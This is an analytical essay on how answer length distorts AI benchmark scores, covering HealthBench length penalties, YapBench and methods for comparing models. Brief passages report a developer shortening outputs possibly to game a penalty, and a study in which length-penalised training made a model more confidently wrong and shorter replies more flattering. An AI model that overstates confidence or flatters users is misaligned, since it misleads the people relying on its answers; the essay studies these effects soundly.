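The company TietAI built MDIA, a medical system that runs on Google's Gemini models. It handles a clinician's question in several steps, including searching medical sources, analyzing the case, writing the answer and checking it. In one version, the developers set the writing step to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and the checking step to trim any answer over 3,000. The instructions were to remove filler, introductions and unnecessary headings, but never drug names and doses, score thresholds, time windows, warning signs or possible diagnoses.

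The table compares this version with an earlier one on HealthBench Professional. The raw scores are estimates, made by adding back OpenAI's penalty at each version's average length.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length in characters | 4,383 | 2,789 |
| Adjusted score, graded by GPT-5.4 | 61.7 | 62.7 |
| Estimated raw score, graded by GPT-5.4 | 68.7 | 65.0 |
| Reported score, graded by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7 | 65.9 |

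Cutting the answers reduced the penalty by 4.7 points, but the adjusted score rose by only 1.1. The raw score therefore probably fell by about 3.6 points. The score from Gemini 2.5 Pro also fell. (One footnote in the paper gives the two Gemini scores in reverse order, but its tables and discussion agree on a fall.)

Even the 1.1-point gain is uncertain, because each score has a standard error of about 2.3 points. Both versions answered the same 525 conversations, so the difference between their scores should be somewhat more precise than that.

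Cruz and Rey-Blanco, who work for TietAI, conclude that the shorter answers kept their clinical content. They cite a drop in the number of conversations scoring zero, from 83 to 80. But a smaller penalty can lift an answer above zero on its own, and counting zeros misses answers that lost only one or two criteria.

Whether this was gaming depends on what the developers cut. Under the penalty, a developer benefits from removing any text that adds less than 1.47 points per 500 characters, and the text cut from MDIA had added about 1.1. The system's output became 36% shorter and its raw score fell by about 5%, a trade that many doctors would probably accept. The penalty is meant to encourage developers to remove text of little value, so the change looks more like the intended improvement than like gaming.

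However, the number of points lost by shortening an answer depends on what the rubric rewards. If no criterion covers references or the reasoning behind a recommendation, removing them doesn't lower the score, even if a doctor would miss them. The developers protected items such as doses and thresholds, which rubrics also tend to cover. Clinicians could settle whether the shorter answers lose anything useful by comparing the two versions without knowing their scores. Cruz and Rey-Blanco did not run this test, but they recommend checking the length correction with clinicians and leaving references out of the character count.

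Their data also suggest that answers can be too short. Answers under 2,000 characters had the lowest average score, 47 points, even though the formula gives them a bonus of up to 5.9 points. Answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters averaged 68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 averaged 71. Cruz and Rey-Blanco think that the shortest answers omit required facts. But the answers in each group respond to different conversations, and some of the shortest may be refusals or failed replies. Differences between conversations may also explain the high average for answers of 4,000 to 5,000 characters, so it is weak evidence against a 3,000-character limit.

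### Training a model to write less

MDIA's developers changed the system's instructions without retraining a model. Training a model with a length penalty can change behavior other than length. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, to write answers that a reward model scored highly. In some runs, they subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times.

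| | No length penalty | Largest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 80% | 84% |

After training with a length penalty, the model wrote 17% less, gave more wrong answers and stated more confidence in them. Its confidence also predicted less reliably which answers were right. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so a developer who checked only that test and the output length would have judged the penalty a success.

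One possible reason is that expressing doubt adds words. Reward models tend to score confident answers higher, and a length penalty further rewards leaving doubts out. This experiment included the penalty in the training reward for a small model, so a penalty on a published benchmark may have a weaker effect. The result still matters to any developer who trains a model to improve its length-adjusted score.

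Shorter answers can also be more flattering. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies by eight models to people who had described a personal conflict online. Other users had judged these people to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. A length correction at HealthBench's rate would therefore favor the less honest reply, though by less than one point.

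Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. Developers need to check what the model writes after training and measure other traits along with length. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for correcting such biases, and none came with enough evidence to show that it had worked without side effects.

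*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) changes how the reward model is trained so that its scores depend less on length, instead of subtracting points for length. This approach performed better than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty.

### YapBench and tasks where a short answer is enough

The case for penalizing length is clearest when a few words answer the question completely. YapBench, by Borisov and colleagues, has 304 prompts of this kind: 126 simple factual questions, 118 requests for one line of code, and 60 unclear messages, such as "help", where the model should briefly ask what the user wants.

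For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient. They then measured how far a model exceeds it:

excess length = the larger of 0 and (length of the model's answer − length of the shortest sufficient answer).

Lengths are in characters and exclude hidden reasoning and formatting marks. For the freezing point of water in Celsius, the shortest sufficient answer is "0", so "0°C" has an excess of 2 characters. An answer that adds the Fahrenheit value and a note about air pressure has an excess of 145. A model's overall figure is the average of its three median excesses, one for each kind of prompt.

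Borisov and colleagues tested 76 models, all from 2025 or earlier, counting some twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. The table shows six of the 76.

| Model | Overall excess | Unclear messages | Simple facts | One-line code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 98 | 27 | 263 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 101 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 285 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 |
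| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 540 | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,427 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

GLM-4.5, the wordiest model, wrote about sixty times as much excess text as GPT-3.5 Turbo, the least wordy. Newer models tended to be slightly wordier (a correlation of 0.21 with release date). The same model can be brief on one kind of prompt and wordy on another. GPT-5 added almost no excess text to answers about simple facts but a good deal to its replies to unclear messages, while Grok 4.1 Fast did the reverse.

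These figures don't measure correctness. If the question is which planet is largest, the shortest sufficient answer is "Jupiter". A model that answers "Saturn" has an excess length of zero, which is a perfect result. False extra text also counts the same as true extra text. In one example, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury as the smallest planet but then falsely added that Pluto has a larger diameter.

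Borisov and colleagues did not check whether answers were correct, because they wanted to measure only length and considered the factual and coding prompts easy for any modern chatbot. GPT-3.5 Turbo therefore ranked first because its answers were short, whether or not they were correct.

Wordiness on simple questions is also a poor guide to length on professional tasks. Across the seven models in both YapBench and GAVEL, the rank correlation between excess length on YapBench's simple prompts and the length of GAVEL's legal summaries is about −0.9. GPT-5 wrote the longest summaries but had the least excess text on the simple prompts. Qwen3 32B had the most excess text on those prompts, yet its summaries were short and left out much of what the experts included. Seven models are too few for the exact figure to mean much, but a penalty based on wordiness on simple questions would fall on the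 wrong models in legal work.

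## How should a reader compare two models whose answers differ in length?

Readers can check many published comparisons with simple arithmetic if they have each model's raw score, length-adjusted score and mean answer length from the same test. If the model with shorter answers has the higher raw score, length can't explain its lead. If the model with longer answers leads, readers can divide the lead by the difference in length to see how much the score would have to rise with length to explain the whole lead. Many leads are smaller than the margin of error, and scores from different companies' reports are often not comparable.

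### Three numbers from one test

Two models with the same length-adjusted score can give very different answers, so a buyer would also want to know their unadjusted scores and answer lengths. With the HealthBench Professional penalty of 1.47 points per 500 characters, a model gets an adjusted score of 57 if it scores 57 before the adjustment with 2,000-character answers, or 71.7 with 7,000-character answers.

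If a report leaves out the length, a reader who knows the penalty can recover it:

length = 2,000 + 500 × (raw score − adjusted score) ÷ penalty.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a HealthBench Professional score of 73.4 before adjusting for length and 59.8 after. The 13.6-point difference implies answers of about 6,600 characters (some 1,100 words), about twice the 3,185 characters that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra. The 6,600 figure is approximate because Anthropic doesn't specify whether the length penalty can push an answer's score below zero.

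Two models are easiest to compare when the one with shorter answers has the higher raw score. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI reports 64.1 points for GPT-5.6 Sol at 3,228 characters and 62.4 for GPT-5.6 Terra at 3,618. Sol scored higher even though length favored Terra, since extra text tends to raise scores on this test. This reasoning fails only if the judge penalizes long answers, as several 2026 judges did with padded answers in head-to-head comparisons.

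### The break-even slope

When the model with longer answers leads, the useful number is the break-even slope, the value of extra text at which the two models would tie:

break-even slope = 500 × (lead in raw score) ÷ (difference in mean length).

Suppose model A scores 62 with answers of 4,000 characters and model B scores 59 with answers of 2,500. A leads by 3 points and writes 1,500 more characters, so deducting 1 point per 500 characters would make them tie. With a larger deduction, B is ahead. At 1.47 points per 500 characters beyond 2,000, A loses 5.9 points and B loses 1.5, which leaves A with 56.1 and B with 57.5.

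Changing the 2,000-character reference length doesn't affect the order, because it moves both scores by the same amount. The reader also only needs to know whether the true value is above or below 1, and doesn't need to trust the figure of 1.47.

The next table applies the formula to pairs of OpenAI models, using the scores and lengths in the company's system cards.

| Benchmark | Longer answers, higher raw score | Shorter answers | Raw lead | Extra characters | Break-even slope | OpenAI's penalty |
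|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | 5.3 | 510 | 5.2 | 1.47 |
| HealthBench Professional | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | 1.0 | 216 | 2.3 | 1.47 |
| HealthBench | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 521 | 2.98 | 2.99 |
| HealthBench | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | 1.5 | 553 | 1.4 | 2.99 |
| HealthBench | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5 | 1.1 | 1,318 | 0.4 | 2.99 |

GPT-5.5 stays ahead of GPT-5.4 unless length raises scores by three and a half times as much as OpenAI estimates. Terra and Sol both have adjusted scores of 57.0 because their break-even slope is almost equal to the penalty, so a slightly different penalty could put either one ahead.

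On Med Evidence Bench, the estimated value of length differed by almost a factor of two between two models answering the same questions. A cautious reader might therefore trust the order of two models only if the break-even slope is less than half or more than twice the estimated penalty. By that rough rule, the correction is not enough to rank GPT-5 against GPT-5.2, Terra against Sol, or A against B, even though B has a higher adjusted score than A.

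The estimate has to come from the same benchmark, since OpenAI's penalties range from 0.20 to 3.92 points across the four versions of HealthBench. If nobody has published one, the shorter answers' average score per 500 characters is a rough upper limit, because later text usually earns less than earlier text, as it did in MA-Bench, the military planning benchmark. B earns 59 points in 2,500 characters, or 11.8 points per 500. Length is therefore unlikely to explain a lead with a break-even slope of 12, but could plausibly explain one with a slope of 1.

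### Is the lead bigger than the margin of error?

A test uses a limited number of questions, and another set of equally good questions would give somewhat different scores. A 95% confidence interval shows how large this variation is. If researchers repeated the test many times with new questions, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true score.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco's medical system had a standard error of about 2.3 points on the 525 conversations of HealthBench Professional, which gives a 95% interval of about ±4.5 points. The difference between two such scores has a larger error because both scores contribute to it. If the errors are independent, its standard error is 2.3 × √2, or about 3.3 points, and its 95% interval is about ±6.4 points. B's adjusted lead of 1.4 points over A is well within that interval.

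The errors are not independent, because both models answer the same conversations and a hard one lowers both scores. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.6 across conversations, the standard error of the difference falls to 2.3 × √(2 × 0.4), or about 2.1 points, and the interval narrows to ±4.0. Calculating this narrower interval requires both models' scores for each conversation, so readers who have only the averages can't do it.

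Adding conversations to a test would improve its precision much more than running the same conversations several times. Suppose scores vary between conversations with a standard deviation of 45 points, and between runs of the same conversation with a standard deviation of 20. One run of 525 conversations then has a standard error of √(45² ÷ 525 + 20² ÷ 525) = 2.15 points. Averaging five runs reduces only the second term, which lowers the standard error to 2.00.

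A rank can mean little when scores are close, as they are on MA-Bench. Its scores usually have intervals of about ±0.08, so two scores must differ by about 0.11 to be clearly distinguishable, if their errors are independent. Claude Opus 5 ranks third with 0.514. The leader is 0.06 ahead and the twelfth model, Qwen3.8-Max, is 0.10 behind, so by this measure Opus could belong anywhere in the top twelve. Comparing the models crisis by crisis would probably separate more of them, because they all planned for the same ten crises.

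Length corrections matter most when two models' scores are close, because even a small correction can change their order. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* lists adjusted HealthBench Professional scores of 60.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the official penalty, 136 characters are worth 0.4 points, so one sentence more or less per answer would close that gap. Chance also matters most when scores are close, and if the correction swaps two models whose scores were already within the margin of error, neither order is reliable.

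### Why scores from different reports don't belong in one table

OpenAI, Anthropic and the independent tester Artificial Analysis all publish length-adjusted scores for HealthBench Professional. Some describe their tests in more detail than others, and the published details differ. The table's third column comes from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

| | OpenAI's system cards | Anthropic's system card | Artificial Analysis |
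|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | Not stated with the health scores | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.4 at low effort |
| Reasoning effort of the tested model | Not stated with the health scores | Maximum | Shown with the model's name |
| Number of runs | Not stated with the health scores | 5 | 4 |
| Length adjustment | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's system cards are the most helpful on length because they list each model's raw score, adjusted score and mean answer length side by side. Anthropic reports less about length but more about the test, including 95% intervals in its charts. Its text gives raw and adjusted scores for Opus 5 but only raw scores for the other Claude models.

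One organization can also use different judges for different tests. Artificial Analysis grades the original HealthBench with GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-5.4, and runs that test only once.

Claude Opus 5's scores show how much these choices matter. At least three groups have published an adjusted HealthBench Professional score for the model, and the table compares each one with a score for GPT-5.6 Sol.

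| Source of the scores | Judge | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sol's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.4 for Opus | 56.4 | 60.5 | 4.1 |
| The developers of KMed-31B | GPT-5-mini | 57.8 | 59.1 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic for Opus, OpenAI for Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 for Opus | 59.8 | 60.5 | 0.7 |

The last row uses each company's figure for its own model. The two models look almost equal there, but Sol is clearly ahead in OpenAI's own tests.

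Reasoning effort probably doesn't explain why Anthropic's score for Opus is 3.4 points higher than OpenAI's. OpenAI reports each model's best result at any effort level, so if it tested maximum effort, the reported score should be at least as high as the result at that setting. The judge is a more likely cause. OpenAI also lets adjusted scores go below zero, and if Anthropic doesn't, its average would be higher. Some of the gap may be due to chance.

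Taking the best score from several settings introduces its own bias, because the highest score is partly due to luck. In the example above, run-to-run variation alone has a standard error of about 0.9 points. If a model were equally good at five effort settings and the testers ran each setting once, the best of the five scores would be about 1 point too high on average. A company that tests its own model at five settings and a rival's at two gives its own model a small advantage.

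Different judges can also make two companies' claims appear to conflict. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had the highest raw score of any model on HealthBench Professional, at 68.2. Anthropic had already reported 73.4 for Opus 5 in July. Combining the two reports would put Opus 5 ahead by 5.2 points on raw scores and Astra ahead by 4.9 points on adjusted scores, but neither gap means much because the scores come from different judges.

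Even scores in the same table can be hard to compare. When Claude Fable 5.1 refused a question in OpenAI's tests, OpenAI substituted an answer from Opus 5, so Fable 5.1's listed score of 58.1 partly reflects Opus 5's answers. Astra's score of 63.4 in the same table is from before OpenAI's correction. OpenAI also warns that its comparison scores for older models come from recent versions of those models and may differ from the scores in earlier system cards.

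The safest comparison is between models that one group tested in the same way, with the same judge. Artificial Analysis comes closest to this for rival companies' models, because it applies the same procedure to all of them. But its medical ranking can't replace a HealthBench table, because none of the ranking's six components, which include health knowledge and work with office files, is a HealthBench test.

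### Length in office, legal and financial benchmarks

Readers can rarely calculate a break-even slope for other professional work. OpenAI's GDPval tasks require documents, slides, diagrams and spreadsheets like those that people in 44 occupations produce. In Artificial Analysis's version, a panel of judge models compares the work of two models at a time, so the judges' preference for longer documents, if they have one, could affect the ratings. Yet of the 23 tests in Artificial Analysis's main tables, only the two HealthBench tests have a length adjustment.

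Reports on these tests often give output tokens instead of answer length. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 took the top two places on GDPval-AA, with ratings of 1861 at maximum effort and 1827 at the next setting down, where it used 25% fewer output tokens. Those tokens probably include the model's reasoning and the commands it ran, so they don't show which setting produced longer documents. A 34-point gap means the higher-rated version wins about 55% of comparisons under the usual rating formula. A modest preference for length could produce that gap.

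Length is harder to measure in professional work than in a chat reply, where testers can count characters. A spreadsheet with more rows isn't necessarily harder to use, and adding words to each slide can make a deck worse. Testers could still publish word counts for memos and reports, and page or slide counts for other files.

Some scoring rules limit the benefit of extra text. In Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of 120 legal drafting tasks, each of three judges passes a document only if it meets every criterion in the rubric. A document scores zero if it contains a material hallucination, meaning an invented claim that matters to the work.

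Suppose a legal memo has to meet twenty criteria and has an independent 95% chance of meeting each one. Its chance of meeting all twenty is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If a longer memo raises each chance to 97%, the chance of meeting all twenty rises to 54%. But a single material hallucination, such as an invented case, can also fail the whole task, so the longer memo is more likely to pass only if the extra text adds less than a 34% risk of one.

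Answer length hardly affects scores on AutomationBench-AA, which includes finance and human resources tasks. A program checks whether the agent made the right changes in simulated business software and left everything else alone. Nobody grades the agent's prose, so writing more doesn't raise its score.

### Choosing a price for length

A buyer has to decide how much extra reading a better answer is worth, because a benchmark's length penalty doesn't measure that. Model A's answers score 3 points higher but are 1,500 characters longer, which adds almost a minute at an ordinary reading speed.

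A hospital buying a tool for quick questions during ward rounds might decide that 3 points aren't worth the extra minute of reading. Its clinicians might also not finish A's answers, since clinicians on MedArena seem to have skimmed long ones. This buyer should apply a large length penalty, perhaps above the official 1.47 points, and then check that the shorter answers still include doses and warnings.

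The best evidence for a purchase like this is a trial at the length the buyer needs. The hospital could ask both models its own questions, limit answers to 150 words, and have clinicians pick the better answer to each question without knowing which model wrote it. About 100 comparisons are barely enough to distinguish a model that wins 60% of the time from one that is equally good. The hospital also wouldn't have to guess how much each model would lose by writing less.

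A law firm that wants every relevant precedent before filing a case should penalize length much less. Missing one controlling decision could lose the case, while an irrelevant paragraph takes a junior lawyer a few seconds to read. For this firm, the raw score and the share of relevant authorities found matter more than the length-adjusted score. Checking citations takes more time than reading extra text. If each citation takes ten minutes to verify, thirty extra citations add five hours of work, however briefly the report describes them. The firm should therefore ask how many citations each model gives and how many are wrong.
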